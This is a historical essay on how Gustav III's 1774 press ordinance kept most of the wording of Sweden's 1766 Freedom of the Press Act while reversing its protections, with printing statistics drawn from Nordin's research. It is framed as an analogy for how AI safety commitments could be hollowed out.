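# Safeguards Kept on Paper While One Party Gains Discretion: Sweden's 1774 Press Act and AI Safety Commitments

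## Sweden's 1766 press law, the 1772 coup and the question for AI commitments

Sweden's Freedom of the Press Act of 2 December 1766 (the 1766 Act) was the first law in the world to guarantee freedom of the press. It ended most prior censorship, meaning the official examination of texts before printing, and opened the state's records to the public. Six years later King Gustav III seized power from the parliament that had passed the Act, and in April 1774 he issued a "renewed" press ordinance (the 1774 Act) that kept most of the old wording but reversed the protection. The case bears on the general question of whether a safeguard can be hollowed out, keeping its name and most of its text while the party it should restrain gains discretion over its effect. Discretion here means the power to choose among outcomes without a fixed standard or an outside judge deciding whether the choice was right.

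The members of parliament who drafted the 1766 Act had thought about this danger. In April 1766 the Third Committee of the Grand Joint Committee, in its *Additional report on the freedom of printing*, warned that "laws are nothing but words and sentences", which a stronger power could bend, ignore or change altogether at no risk to itself.

The same question arises for AI safety commitments, which are promises or legal duties meant to limit the dangers of the most capable AI models. They include joint pledges, safety frameworks and laws, which differ in who controls them. Developers, the companies that train such models (including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), sign joint pledges, often at the invitation of governments, and each developer then decides how to carry them out. A safety framework is a single developer's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what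 it will do if it finds them. The developer writes the policy, applies it and can rewrite it. Legislatures pass laws, and regulators and courts apply them. A developer cannot change a law on its own, though officials may have considerable discretion over how strictly to enforce it and against whom.

### The Riksdag, the parties and the censor

For half a century before the coup, Sweden's king had very little power. The absolute monarch Charles XII died in battle in 1718, after eighteen years of war, and a new constitution followed. The book historian Jonas Nordin (2025), in *An indispensable means in a free state*, calls the result essentially a republic. A sixteen-member Council of the Realm governed the country. The king chaired it but had only two votes and a casting vote, so the members could easily outvote him. The Council answered to the Riksdag, the parliament, where four Estates (Nobles,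 Clergy, Burghers and Peasants) voted separately. In a 2016 speech, *The Swedish Freedom of Print Act of 1776* (the printed title has the year wrong), Nordin said that roughly sixty per cent of adult men could take part in elections, directly or indirectly, a far higher share than in any other European country. Swedes at the time already called the period the Age of Liberty.

Two parties formed in the Riksdag in the 1730s. The Hats looked to France for support and favoured an active financial policy. The Caps, whose name began as an insult from their opponents, wanted peace with Russia and more care with public money. Both were loose voting coalitions rather than organisations with members. By the 1760s many commoners had come to prefer the Caps to the more aristocratic Hats, who had been in power for a generation.

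An official called the *censor librorum*, whose office dated from 1684, controlled printing together with the Chancery Board, the government department above him. In 1727 Anders Bachmanson, a member of the Burghers, moved to abolish prior censorship. The Board replied that Sweden already had freedom of the press, since anyone could print anything that was not seditious, blasphemous, defamatory or immoral. The censor and the Board decided whether a text fell into one of those categories.

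The drafting committee later reviewed the censorship records. The Third Committee's *Report on the freedom of writing and printing*, from December 1765, traces the problem with censorship to the censor's instructions, which told him to reject writings that were "harmful", "vexatious", "objectionable" or "indecent" without defining these words. The Board banned the royal architect's travel diary because it mentioned the fire risk to the battle fleet at Karlskrona, where the ships lay among timber buildings, though it later changed its mind. In 1748 the king, at the request of the Estates, expressly allowed people to publish their thoughts on finance, trade and farming. The Board then declared, without a royal decree, that this freedom did not cover the government's executive acts or anything that passed judgment on existing regulations. The king's permission remained in force, but critics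 of economic policy could publish little under it.

Parties also used censorship against their rivals. In 1755 the Hats started Sweden's first political journal, *En Ärlig Swensk* ("An Honest Swede"). The Hats controlled the censor's office, so the Caps had to circulate their replies in handwriting. The head of the government, Anders Johan von Höpken, defended the journal in the Council with a speech on the freedom of the press. Four years later he presided over the interrogation of Peter Forsskål, a young philosopher at Uppsala who had published an eight-page pamphlet on civil liberty with the censor's approval. Forsskål kept asking which law he had broken, and his questioners could not find one. The government banned the pamphlet anyway and made owning, selling or distributing it punishable by a fine of 1,000 silver daler, about eighteen months' wages for a ship's captain. Its search found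 79 of the 500 copies.

### What the 1766 Act guaranteed

The Caps won the election of 1765, and the new Riksdag set up the Third Committee to prepare a press law. The committee had fifteen members from all four Estates and met 21 times in eleven months. Anders Chydenius, a chaplain from Finland (then part of the Swedish kingdom), was one of its driving forces.

The Third Committee's main complaint about censorship was the discretion it gave officials, more than its severity. The committee said that the censor and the Board had contradicted each other and themselves, banning a manuscript one year and passing it another, although the law had not changed. It argued that a prosecutor who was also the judge could twist even the clearest law "in a hundred ways". It saw the same danger in having a special court try press offences. If that court shared the censor's outlook and interests, the committee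 warned, freedom of writing "would survive in name only".

The Act that came out of this work has fifteen sections in the English translation by Giles and Graves (2016), *His Majesty's Gracious Ordinance Regarding the Freedom of Writing and of the Press*. Its preamble abolished the office of censor, but a printer still needed written consent from the nearest consistory, the church's regional governing body, for any manuscript that touched on doctrine. The committee had wanted to end censorship of religious works too, but the Clergy would have voted down the whole bill without this concession. Officials also kept control over imported books.

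The exclusivity principle came next, under which only expression the Act expressly forbids can lead to prosecution. The first three sections prohibit printing attacks on the Lutheran faith or the fundamental laws; insults to the royal house, the councillors, the Estates, officials, private citizens or foreign rulers; and the promotion of vice. Section 5 forbids anyone to extend these prohibitions or interpret them beyond their "literal wording". Section 13 adds that everything else is free, and that officials may not stop a publication on the excuse that it contains criticism.

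The list was long and parts of it were harsh; a writer who insulted the Estates could be put to death. Nordin and Laursen (2020), in *Northern Declarations of Freedom of the Press*, find "a great deal of interpretive leeway" for punishing authors and publishers under these headings. That is fair, since "disparaging" is hardly more exact than "objectionable". They still see the exclusivity principle as the Act's real importance, and the Forsskål affair shows why. A man in Forsskål's position could now demand that the prosecutor point to a line in the statute, and without one the case had to fail.

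He could demand it in an ordinary court. Press cases had to begin with a legal summons and give both sides full procedural rights, and the Chancery lost its role as accuser and judge. Any subject could bring a case, but a plaintiff who sued without good cause faced the punishment the accused would have suffered and had to compensate all losses.

Liability fell on the author alone. He could stay anonymous, in which case the printer kept written proof of his identity. If a prosecution came, the printer had to name the author or be held liable in his place. Lars Magnusson's *Commentary on the Report and on the Additional report on the freedom of printing* recounts how Niclas von Oelreich, the censor at the time, defended his office before the committee and argued that if printers were liable, fear would make them reject anything controversial. Chydenius, who had earlier favoured making printers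 responsible, changed his mind, possibly because of Oelreich.

The longest part of the Act deals with official records. Anyone could obtain and print court documents, the correspondence of government departments, and the minutes of the Riksdag, with exceptions for secret dealings with foreign powers and some other matters. The public could also see how each judge had voted on a case. An official who refused or obstructed a request lost his post. Nordin considers this access the actual purpose of the law and press freedom the means to it, and the Act's provisions fit that reading.

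### Effects from 1767 to 1772

The Act reached the public in February 1767, when priests read it aloud in church after the sermon, as they did with all new laws. Within weeks the Council received its first request for records, from Daniel Tilas, the governor of Dalarna, who wanted to see how it had decided three official appointments. The councillors debated what counted as a request. One thought a spoken request was enough. Another held that the Council could not treat a request as an application, because an application can be refused. The majority required a written request on stamped paper, for which the applicant paid a fee, and Tilas got his copies.

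Some councillors wanted to go further and obstruct release, as Nordin mentions in a shorter Swedish account, *1766 års tryckfrihetsförordning* (2025), but they had little success. Nordin counted 86 requests in the Council's minutes between February 1767 and 30 July 1772. The Council granted 72 in full and 6 in part, and refused 8. Five of the refusals date from March and April 1767, when no routine yet existed, and the Council withdrew another within a month. The last two concerned a single matter, in which the Riksdag overruled the Council and the minutes were printed. The Council therefore did not have the final say over access to its own papers. It also kept lists of what it had released and summoned printers who were slow to publish, because access was meant to serve public debate.

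Printing grew quickly. The National Library of Sweden holds 749 political pamphlets from 1760 to 1779, and nearly 600 of them appeared from 1767 to 1772. That is about 99 a year, compared with roughly 11 a year in the rest of the period. Surviving collections are never complete, but missing pamphlets are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The number of newspapers and journals in Stockholm also rose, from 11 in 1760 to 28 in 1770. The growth started from a small base. In 1775 Sweden had 28 printers, while the thirteen British colonies in North America, with fewer people and no such statute, had about four times as many.

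The content of the pamphlets mattered as much as their number. Commoners used the press to attack the privileges of the nobility, and in 1771 the Riksdag received three bills to extend rights across the Estates. The most notorious pamphlet, *Den ofrälse soldaten* ("The Commoner Soldier"), accused noble officers of beating their men and abandoning them under fire. It had a print run of 3,000 copies and led to a court case. Its probable author, a former naval officer named Lars Anders Chierlin, published documents to support its accusations, and the Svea Court of Appeal in Stockholm acquitted him. His opponents appealed to the king.

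### A law "like a constitution"

At the committee's first meeting, in August 1765, Chydenius said that the law must be difficult to repeal when the government changed. So the committee made it part of the constitution. A constitutional law needed the votes of all four Estates, while an ordinary law needed only three.

The Estates voted in October 1766. The Burghers and the Peasants supported the bill without reservation, and the Clergy supported it with censorship of theology left in. The Nobles voted against it, mainly because they held that public access to records conflicted with the Instrument of Government, Sweden's constitution. The Act therefore passed as ordinary law. Chydenius could not vote because the Riksdag had expelled him in July over a pamphlet against his own party's monetary policy. Magnusson has no doubt that Chydenius's defence of publishing political documents contributed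 to the expulsion. The king did not sign the Act until December because the court was busy with the wedding of the crown prince, the future Gustav III.

In place of the missing vote, the drafters inserted what Nordin (2023), in *Commentary on The Swedish Freedom of the Press Ordinance (1766)*, calls a "cryptic phrase". In the English translation of Section 14, the freedom of the press is "provided by an unalterable Constitution". The Swedish text offers subjects all the security that an unalterable fundamental law brings, without quite stating that the Act is one. Nordin sums it up for Swedish readers as "like a constitution, but not a real constitution". The wording has continued to cause confusion. Nordin himself described the Act as a constitutional law in a 2016 speech, and his later accounts explain why it was not.

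Section 14 also tried to protect the Act against reinterpretation, which was unusual for a law of this age. It forbade anyone to advocate "even the slightest distortion or limitation" of the Act, and the king undertook not to permit any alteration or interpretation that might narrow the freedom it gave. But the penalty for advocating a limit was the king's "royal disfavour". Other offences under the Act carried a stated fine or loss of office, while section 14 specified no sum, court or procedure. It also made no provision for a king who broke his word.

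In 1766 this probably looked harmless. Every Swedish law was issued in the king's name as a matter of form, and a king whom the Council could outvote posed little threat. As a further protection, another ordinance, from November 1766, gave voters a share in the amendment power, the power to change a safeguard's text. Constitutional amendments and major changes to the law now needed decisions at two successive sessions of the Riksdag, with an election in between. This rule made it hard for a majority to act hastily, but it could not stop someone who could do without the Riksdag.

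### The coup of August 1772

Gustav III came to the throne in 1771, determined to restore the power of the monarchy. The nobility had been the main opponents of this for fifty years, but attacks on their privileges, spread in large part by the free press, brought them over to the king's side. Nordin thinks the coup would have failed without their support. The Act thus helped to produce the alliance that ended it. The peasantry, who had always liked the king, supported him too.

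The coup took place in Stockholm on 19 August 1772. Two days later, Gustav III presented the Riksdag with a new constitution that he had drafted himself. Armed soldiers stood outside the hall. The Estates heard the text read aloud once and accepted it by acclamation. The constitution repealed every constitutional statute adopted after 1680, the year an earlier king, Charles XI, had made himself absolute. By choosing that date, Gustav could present himself as a constitutional monarch who did not want absolute power, which Nordin considers far from his real intentions. The Council, which had governed until then, became an advisory body.

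His first proclamation banned the names of the old parties in public speech and writing. The official purpose was to heal the country's divisions, but people understood the ban as a warning to stay out of politics, and political writing more or less stopped. Nordin attributes the silence more to authors' caution than to coercion, although there was some coercion too. In May 1773 the government confiscated *The Commoner Soldier*, the pamphlet that the Svea Court of Appeal had cleared.

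Nobody had yet repealed the 1766 Act by name, but it was unclear whether it was still law. It had lapsed with the other constitutional statutes if it counted as one, but should have survived if it was an ordinary law, as the vote of 1766 implied. The phrase in Section 14 that was meant to make the Act safer was now the best argument that it had lapsed. Nordin and Laursen write that the coup invalidated the Act, but people in office at the time were less certain. The Chancellor of Justice, who was responsible for prosecuting press offences, wanted the point cleared up. So did the Council, where most members took the Act to be suspended and hoped that a commission would draft a revised one. The Svea Court of Appeal thought that freedom of expression was incompatible with a form of government in which officials answered to the king rather than to the people. When its opinion became known, newspapers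 argued both sides.

Nordin relates that, about a year and a half after the coup, the Court asked Gustav III to rule on whether the Act was still in force.

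## How the 1774 Act kept the text and reversed the rule

Gustav III replied that the 1766 Act had certainly lapsed, but that the important question was whether it had been useful or harmful. In Nordin's summary of the reply, the king argued that freedom of the press did no harm in principle, only when people abused it, and that the old form of government had corrupted its effects. He said that danger was gone because the new constitution rested on liberty and security, and that he would issue an "improved" law.

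The Svea Court had put its question to the king, who had the most to gain from the answer. His reply also released him from the promise that his father, Adolf Fredrik, had given in section 14. While the Act was law, the king could not cut it back without breaking that promise, but if it had lapsed with the old constitution, the promise no longer bound him and whatever he now granted was a gift.

### The king's draft and his speech

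By then writers and printers had spent twenty months without a settled law. *En revolution i tryck* (Nordin 2020), a study of Swedish printing in these years, describes the time between the coup and April 1774 as practically a lawless state. The Council still hoped for a commission. Its members might have objected to particular changes, and they would probably have left minutes, as the Third Committee had.

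On 26 April 1774, a couple of weeks after the councillors had given their view, the king brought the Council a finished ordinance that he had drafted alone. He also dictated a speech for the minutes praising press freedom, which he said stimulated the nation's ingenuity and let the sovereign learn of abuses in his kingdom. According to *Tryckfrihet* (Nordin 2022), an essay on the history of the Swedish word for press freedom, he complained in the same speech that people had treated this freedom wilfully and arbitrarily while the parties ruled. He said that under his constitution the government could handle it with the strength that public peace required. The Third Committee had accused the censors of arbitrariness, and Gustav III now made the same accusation about the years without a censor.

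In an older version of the scene, friendlier to the king, the councillors urge him to repeal the law and he refuses. In *A History of Sweden* (Grimberg, 1935), a popular history, he answers that a free press lets a king hear truths that others conceal from him. Nordin's account does not support the claim that the councillors urged repeal, since most of them wanted a revised law. Some may well have disliked press freedom, however. Fredrik Axel von Fersen, a councillor and a critic of the king, later called it "contrary to the principles of a monarchical form of government".

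Grimberg also writes that Gustav III "in the main confirmed" the ordinance of 1766. He is right if the two Acts are compared by how many words they share.

### The clauses the king kept

The new law even had nearly the same title. The 1766 Act's title in English is *His Majesty's Gracious Ordinance Regarding the Freedom of Writing and of the Press*. The king added "renewed" before "ordinance" and "and decree" after it. He dated his Act from Stockholm Castle, whereas the earlier one had come from the Council Chamber.

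Nordin finds most of the text identical in the two Acts and calls the changes cunning and almost unnoticeable. One surviving clause let people state their thoughts on anything that concerned the rights and duties of citizens and might bring some improvement or prevent harmful consequences. Both Acts extended this freedom to laws already in force. The clause soon proved useful to Anders Chydenius, the chaplain who had done much for the 1766 Act. In *Uplysningar wid den ändring* ("Information on the Change"), he discussed a royal letter of June 1774 about shipping, and his modern editors quote the clause of the new Act that allowed such discussion.

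The clause in the 1766 Act also included laws "which may be promulgated hereafter". The editors' quotation from the 1774 Act ends with laws already established. The king may have removed future laws from the clause, or the editors may have stopped quoting there. Either way, Chydenius wrote as though he could discuss both adopted and intended measures.

### How a few edits reversed the rule

The exclusivity principle of the 1766 Act was a form of *nullum crimen sine lege*, no crime without a law. The 1774 Act reversed it. Nordin explains that anything the new law did not expressly allow could be prosecuted.

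The structure of the 1766 text helps explain how the king could do this with so little editing. Sections 1 to 3 list what nobody may print, and the much longer later sections list what people may print. The permitted subjects include the learned disciplines, trade and handicrafts, the activities of government departments, treaties with foreign powers, court records, parliamentary minutes and the history of former kings, including their "malicious and even cruel" deeds. Most of these subjects needed no permission, because no prohibition covered them. Section 13 of *His Majesty's Gracious Ordinance Regarding the Freedom of Writing* reflects this by calling a full list of subjects "too long-winded".

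The permitted subjects were therefore examples. The king did not need to change the list's wording, because once he reversed the general rule, the same list marked the limits of what a writer could safely print.

Qualifying phrases changed function in the same way. In the 1766 Act, the words about improvement and harmful consequences explained why discussing the law was good. A writer whose pamphlet improved nothing was still safe, because he had broken no prohibition. The 1774 Act used those words to define which discussion was permitted, so officials had to decide whether a particular pamphlet could bring an improvement. Chydenius's editors describe the 1774 Act as promising the same freedom in principle while giving the authorities room for their own interpretations.

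The 1766 Act also had vague words, but it held officials to a literal reading of them. Strict reading protects writers when it is applied to prohibitions, but it narrows what permissions allow. Even a scrupulous judge who kept closely to the text could therefore convict more people under the 1774 Act.

### Death for the author, shared liability for the printer

Nordin writes that the king reinstated the death penalty for seditious writing. The 1766 Act had kept that penalty for insults to the Estates, but its section 2 set only a fine of 300 silver daler for challenging or attacking the constitution's fundamental laws. In the 1774 Act, the heaviest penalty protected the king's own system of government.

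The scope of the capital offence is less certain. "Seditious writing" suggests a call to resist the government. Chydenius's editors describe the offence more broadly, saying it was a capital crime to criticise the government, the fundamental law, the Instrument of Government or the royal assurance (the formal pledge a Swedish king gave on his accession). If they are right, an author could commit the offence without urging anyone to act.

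The constitution had changed as well. Section 2 of the 1766 Act had described the constitution it protected, under which the king governed with the Council's advice and never against it, and nobody could make a law, raise a tax or start a war without the Estates' consent. Little of this was still true after the coup, so the king can hardly have kept the section word for word. The ban on attacking the constitution, which had once protected limits on royal power, now protected a constitution that the king had written himself.

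The printer's position changed most sharply when a text attacked the fundamental laws. He now shared responsibility with its author, and naming the author no longer cleared him. In *Tryckfrihet*, Nordin quotes the king calling such a printer "Wår och Rikets Fiende", an enemy of the king and the realm.

The 1774 Act's effect on public access to official records is less clear. Nordin lists access among the elements that a press law of 1810 revived, so it must have lapsed or withered before then, but not necessarily in 1774.

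### Who could change the law

The 1774 Act also transferred the power to legislate on press freedom from the Riksdag to the king. Nordenstreng, in *Freedom of Speech in Finland 1766-2016*, writes that this took away the constitutional status of press freedom, although the Nobles' vote in 1766 had already denied the earlier Act that status. The transfer of power matters more. All four Estates had voted on the 1766 Act, and the two-session rule of the same year would have slowed any major change to it. In 1774 the king wrote the law himself and announced it to a Council that could only advise him.

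This made the rest of the Act less secure, including the parts Gustav III had copied faithfully. A writer could rely on the clause about discussing laws only as long as the king left it alone. Gustav could revise the Act whenever he liked, and did so in 1780 with a supplementary ordinance.

### Control without a censor

General prior censorship did not return in 1774, so a printer could still publish a political pamphlet without first asking an official for permission. The king controlled the press through the punishment that the printer and author could face afterwards.

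Much of the control under the old censorship had also worked this way. Nordin points out that the vague rules led writers to censor themselves, and the system depended on this because the censor's organisation was small. Printers and booksellers could also face prosecution, which made them cautious. The 1774 Act brought back the open-ended offences and the printer's liability but not the censor, who had been the most visible and most resented part of the old system.

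For a printer this could be worse than having a censor. When the Crown introduced its first general censorship rules in 1661, it inspected books after printing and before distribution. A year later it began to examine manuscripts instead. Nordin explains that this was meant to protect printers, who could lose the cost of a whole edition if the authorities disliked it. Approval had offered the trade some security, although Peter Forsskål's experience in 1759 showed how little it could protect an author. After 1774 a printer with a doubtful manuscript had no censor to approve it. He had to guess how an official would read it later, and he risked much more than the cost of the paper.

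The censor Niclas von Oelreich had described this danger to the Third Committee. A printer earned little from any single pamphlet but could lose everything by printing it, so he had good reason to be stricter than a court would have been.

### One pamphlet under the two Acts

The shipping question that Chydenius wrote about is a good test of the difference. In 1765 the towns of Ostrobothnia, his home region on the Finnish coast, had received the freedom to run their own shipping. The king's letter of 15 June 1774 changed the terms. Suppose a bolder author than Chydenius writes a pamphlet arguing that the new decree will damage the towns' trade. He then blames the constitution for allowing such a decree to be made without the people it affects.

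Under the 1766 Act, the criticism of the decree is plainly lawful, and a prosecutor could cite nothing in the statute against it. Section 5 lists commerce among the free subjects and extends the freedom to all laws and regulations, and section 13 protects "censure, blame or criticism".

Even in 1766, the attack on the constitution exposes the author to a fine of 300 daler, because section 5 allows discussion of the law only as long as it does not offend against the constitutional foundations in section 2. Judging by the captain's wages that Nordin uses to explain Forsskål's case, the fine is a little over five months' pay, which would hurt but would not ruin everyone. The author can argue before an ordinary court that blaming a constitution falls short of assailing it, and the judge is not allowed to read the prohibition beyond its literal wording. The court can impound the copies during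 the trial and, if it finds the pamphlet harmful, destroy them, including the lawful pages on shipping. The printer faces no further risk once he names the author.

Under the 1774 Act, the author can still point to a clause that permits him to discuss the royal shipping decree. He is probably safe if officials accept that his criticism could lead to an improvement. But by the editors' account, the Act also made it a capital crime to criticise the government. Because the decree came from the king, a complaint about it could count either as permitted criticism of his regulations or as criticism of his government, and an official would decide which.

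The author now risks his life for blaming the constitution, and the printer is also liable for the text. A sensible printer will ask the author to cut the pages that do this. He may also refuse the pages on shipping, because a prosecutor might read a complaint about trade as a complaint about the king.

The 1766 Act therefore already allowed people to discuss laws but forbade them to attack the constitution. Gustav III kept this distinction but made it less clear. He also raised the penalty for attacking the constitution from a fine to death and extended liability to the printer.

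Chydenius stayed well within what was permitted. Before he said anything about shipping, he praised the king at length, including for the freedom to examine the good and harmful effects of existing laws. He added that anyone who dared to stain the name of Gustav III would be unworthy of the king's protection, and that open discussion served the king better than secret whispering, which only spread suspicion. Eighteenth-century authors often flattered kings, and Chydenius may have meant every word, so it would be rash to read the praise simply as fear. Still, he took care to state which permission he was using, which the 1766 Act had made unnecessary.

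### Why the king kept the name

Gustav III issued a new law under the old name, even though he could have abandoned press freedom altogether and cited the Svea Court's opinion in support. He must have seen some value in keeping the name.

Gustav III's own explanation, that a free press informs the king, deserves some credit. A ruler who depends on his officials for news will hear little about their failings, but he may learn about a bad regulation from a pamphlet. The 1774 Act suits that purpose fairly well, since his subjects could tell him what was wrong with a regulation as long as they did not trace the fault to his own power. That purpose is much narrower than the one in the 1766 preamble, which promised the public useful knowledge and a better understanding of how it was governed.

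The king also had an audience abroad in mind. He thought of writing to Voltaire, the most famous author of the French Enlightenment, to advertise his liberal credentials. Gunnar von Proschwitz printed an undated draft of the letter in a 1986 edition of the king's correspondence, but the king seems never to have sent it. An unsent draft is weak evidence of why he made the law. It does suggest that he saw some value in the reputation it brought, and a foreign admirer was unlikely to compare the two Swedish texts line by line.

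The comparison was easier to make in Sweden, because priests had read the 1766 Act aloud in churches only seven years before. Selected Works, the modern edition of Chydenius's writings, describes the 1774 law as much more restrictive but notes that the king played down the changes. Keeping most of the old wording helped him do so. According to Nordin, Gustav III used the same method elsewhere in his reign, taking over the political vocabulary of the Age of Liberty and giving it new meanings. Nordin likens this to newspeak.

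Nordin doubts that Gustav III would have introduced even this limited freedom on his own initiative. He thinks the king felt obliged to keep it because the years of open debate had given Swedes a civic language that a king could no longer openly reject.

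## Control of printing without a censor, 1774 to 1844

The 1774 Act made the printer share an author's liability only when a text attacked the fundamental laws. On 6 May 1780 Gustav III issued a supplementary ordinance that made the printer solely liable for every press offence short of treason. He could issue it alone because he had already taken from the Riksdag the power to legislate on the press.

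Nordin calls the new arrangement *boktryckarcensur*, "printer censorship", because it moved control to the point of production.

### The printer as censor

The ordinance worked because of how the pamphlet trade was organised. Authors often paid for printing in advance, so a printer lost little if the authorities seized the edition. Under the 1766 Act he could also avoid punishment by naming the author. This is why Nordin, in *En revolution i tryck*, likens pamphlets to a hit-and-run business. After 1780 naming the author no longer protected the printer. He faced the whole penalty, and the author faced none unless the offence was treason.

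An author could therefore be bolder than before, but he still needed someone willing to print his work. Stockholm, the centre of the trade, had ten printers in 1771. Officials could frighten these few printers much more easily than they could trace anonymous authors, because they knew where to find the printers and each had presses to lose.

Printers' refusals also left little trace. The Third Committee had built its case against the old censorship on the censor's own records, which let it compare decisions. A printer who turned down a manuscript issued no decision that a later committee could examine, and the author had nobody to appeal to.

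Nordin also lists arbitrary enforcement, bribes and threats among the king's methods, but only in a single sentence, so it is hard to judge how much each contributed. Arbitrary enforcement probably strengthened the ordinance most. If officials had prosecuted consistently, printers would have learned the limits and printed everything up to them. Because printers could not predict prosecutions, they had to stay well within those limits.

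The king also wanted writers who would praise him. Carl Christoffer Gjörwell, a leading newspaper publisher, had worked for the Hats before he switched his loyalty to the king. The historian Mathias Persson's *Sanning och lydnad* ("Truth and Obedience") takes its title from Gjörwell's motto. Gjörwell believed that a journalist had a sacred duty to keep "an obedient pen" and never write against the laws, the king or his fellow subjects.

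Gjörwell's *Almänna tidningar* reported the coup within two days and ranked Gustav III above the two earlier Swedish kings of that name. In 1789, a year after a group of officers conspired against the king's war with Russia, his war supplement described the armed forces as united. He gained financially from serving the powerful, but Persson finds that he was also deeply devoted to Gustav III, even after the king's death.

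Historians disagree about how independent Gjörwell was. Ingemar Oscarsson finds critical remarks only in Gjörwell's private letters, but Stig Boberg, who wrote a 1951 study of the king's press policy, thinks Gjörwell could keep some distance from royal propaganda.

Royalist writers also redefined "freedom." Before the coup, the word had meant the Riksdag's independence from the crown. Afterwards, Persson explains, it meant national independence and the absence of aristocratic oppression, both of which the king could claim to have secured.

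Opponents could still write by hand, as the Caps had done in the 1750s. Nordin cites Annie Mattsson's 2010 study of the handwritten libels that circulated against Gustav III.

### New controls in 1785, 1798 and 1802

Newspapers gave the government another way to control the press, because a newspaper had to appear every week and its owner had a steady income to protect, while a pamphlet's publisher was done once he had sold it. The power to withdraw newspapers, which meant stopping a title from appearing at all, dates from 1785, the year Elmar Nyman's 1963 history of it, *Indragningsmakt och tryckfrihet 1785–1810*, begins. Nordin cites Nyman and Boberg on how the king tightened restrictions until press freedom "remained only in name".

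After Gustav III's assassination in 1792, open censorship returned for a few months. A new ordinance then briefly restored press freedom, but officials gradually narrowed it in practice, often citing the unrest that followed the French Revolution.

On 26 March 1798 Gustav IV Adolf complained that writers had abused press freedom in subject and style. He called it his royal duty to see that nobody used this freedom against its "true and right purpose". His father had made much the same argument in 1774.

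Anyone printing a periodical now had to tell the authorities in advance which subjects it would cover. A printer who lacked permission, or who departed from the announced subjects, risked heavy fines and the loss of his right to print. Officials approved the subjects and left the printer to judge the text. At times they applied the same control to books and pamphlets, although no law allowed this.

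On 23 February 1802 the king instructed the court chancellor and a new official, the ombudsman for bookselling and printing, to supervise printing houses, bookshops, lending libraries and book auctions. Nordin describes their instruction as almost a copy of the one the first censor had received in 1688. The 1688 instruction, in thirteen points, required the censor to examine every manuscript in Stockholm, make regular rounds of the bookshops and printing houses, and ask all printers for lists of their work every six months.

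The 1802 rules were less exact. "Censorship" had become a hated word, so the government could not openly set out what its new officials were to do, and Nordin thinks the vagueness allowed even more arbitrary decisions. Public dislike of censorship may have left writers worse off in this case, because a written list of duties would at least have limited what the officials could do.

### What Swedes printed after 1772

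Printing continued under these controls, but what Swedes printed changed, and political pamphlets changed most. Nordin's count of the National Library's collection falls from about 99 political pamphlets a year in 1767–1772 to almost none after the coup. *Ett år med fritt ord* (Nordin 2017), an essay on the 250th anniversary of the 1766 Act, offers a cruder measure that covers a longer period. Nordin compares the number of boxes of political pamphlets the library holds from each period, with about fifty pamphlets in each box.

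| | Before the 1766 Act | Around the years of freedom | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes of political pamphlets | 6 (1700–1765) | 23 (1766–1772) | 2 (to 1809) |
| New newspapers a year | about 1.5 (1720–1766) | about 12.5 (1767–1774) | about 5.5 (1774–1792) |
| Printed court documents a year | 17 (1735–1766) | 124 (1767–1772) | 23 (1773–1799) |

Twenty-three boxes would hold about 1,150 pamphlets, roughly twice Nordin's count of titles for those years. The boxes probably contain duplicates or a wider range of material, so the proportions are more reliable than the totals.

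Newspapers did much better than pamphlets. The rate at which they were founded fell by more than half after 1774 but stayed well above the old level. Nordin points out that this rate is a weak guide to how much people could read, because more than half of the new titles closed within a year. He thinks the years of freedom had created a demand for reading matter that outlasted them. He also hypothesizes that some political debate moved from pamphlets to newspapers, which had to fill their columns whether or not the Riksdag was sitting. This debate was probably tamer, because a scandalous article could discredit a whole newspaper and, in the worst case, lead the authorities to confiscate the printer's equipment.

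Nordin's articles differ on how far total output fell after the coup. *An indispensable means in a free state* (2025) reports that recorded titles rose from about 450 a year to over 850 in 1767–1772, followed by an "immediate drop to previous figures" after the coup. *En revolution i tryck* (2020) finds that output fell but stayed above its pre-1766 level and kept growing slowly, returning to the levels of 1767–1772 only after 1809.

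Both articles draw on the same database of early Swedish printing and average the figures over six years, so different evidence is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The 2020 account seems safer to rely on because it discusses the data at length and counts official notices separately, while the 2025 article makes its remark in passing. The 2020 account also suggests that pamphlets alone could account for the sharp rise and fall, since without them the number of titles grows fairly steadily through the century. The average length of a publication fell during the years of freedom and then rose again, as one would expect if short pamphlets had come and gone.

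The database omits periodicals and much small printed matter, so its totals are incomplete for every period. They probably understate activity after 1772 in particular, when newspapers were becoming more important.

The printing trade kept expanding. Printing houses opened in Vänersborg in 1774, Vaasa in 1776 and Falun in 1786, and Lund gained a second one in 1788. A printer could make a living under Gustav III if he chose his texts with care.

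### How much of the silence came from the 1774 Act

Pamphlet publishing collapsed in 1772, more than a year before the 1774 Act, so the Act cannot have caused the collapse. It followed the coup and the king's ban on the old party names, which he issued on 24 August 1772, five days after the coup. The ban named no penalty, and Nordin thinks this made the warning more insidious, since nobody could tell what the punishment for a breach would be. Press freedom had lasted less than six years, and writers and printers remembered well when it was wise to censor themselves.

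Gustav III also stopped calling the Riksdag regularly, which removed the usual occasion for political writing. During the Age of Liberty, the Riksdag had met about every three years, and most pamphlets appeared around its sessions. Even in 1767, the first full year of press freedom, total output dipped slightly because no Riksdag was sitting.

This explanation is incomplete. Gustav III summoned the Estates in 1778, 1786, 1789 and 1792, and his son summoned them in 1800. The two boxes of pamphlets in the National Library cover all these sessions. If the lack of a Riksdag had been the main obstacle, pamphlets should have come back in some number whenever it met. The number of printed court documents also fell by about four-fifths, even though people went to court whether or not the Riksdag was sitting, which suggests another cause.

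Some readers may also have tired of the pamphlets. Titles such as *Bref ifrån tjufwar och skälmar til deras förswarare* ("Letter from Thieves and Rogues to Their Defenders") made public debate coarser, and Nordin thinks many people probably greeted the king's restrictions with relief. However, he says historians know very little about what the general public thought of press freedom.

The government could suppress a pamphlet even before the 1774 Act. It confiscated *The Commoner Soldier* eleven months before the Act, although the Svea Court of Appeal had acquitted Lars Anders Chierlin, the probable author. *The Commoner Soldier* praised press freedom as the commoners' protection against oppression and argued that the constitution's real purpose was to carry out the people's will, as expressed by the three commoner Estates.

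His opponents had appealed to the king, so the seizure may have followed some legal form. It is unlikely to have undone the pamphlet's influence, since two editions had appeared from 1771 onwards. It probably had its main effect on other writers and printers, who saw that an acquittal no longer settled the matter.

The printing figures cannot isolate the Act's effect. The pamphlet series ends in 1772, and the later series for court documents starts in 1773. Only the newspaper series is divided at 1774, but its middle period includes about twenty months between the coup and the Act, so the decline may have begun before the Act.

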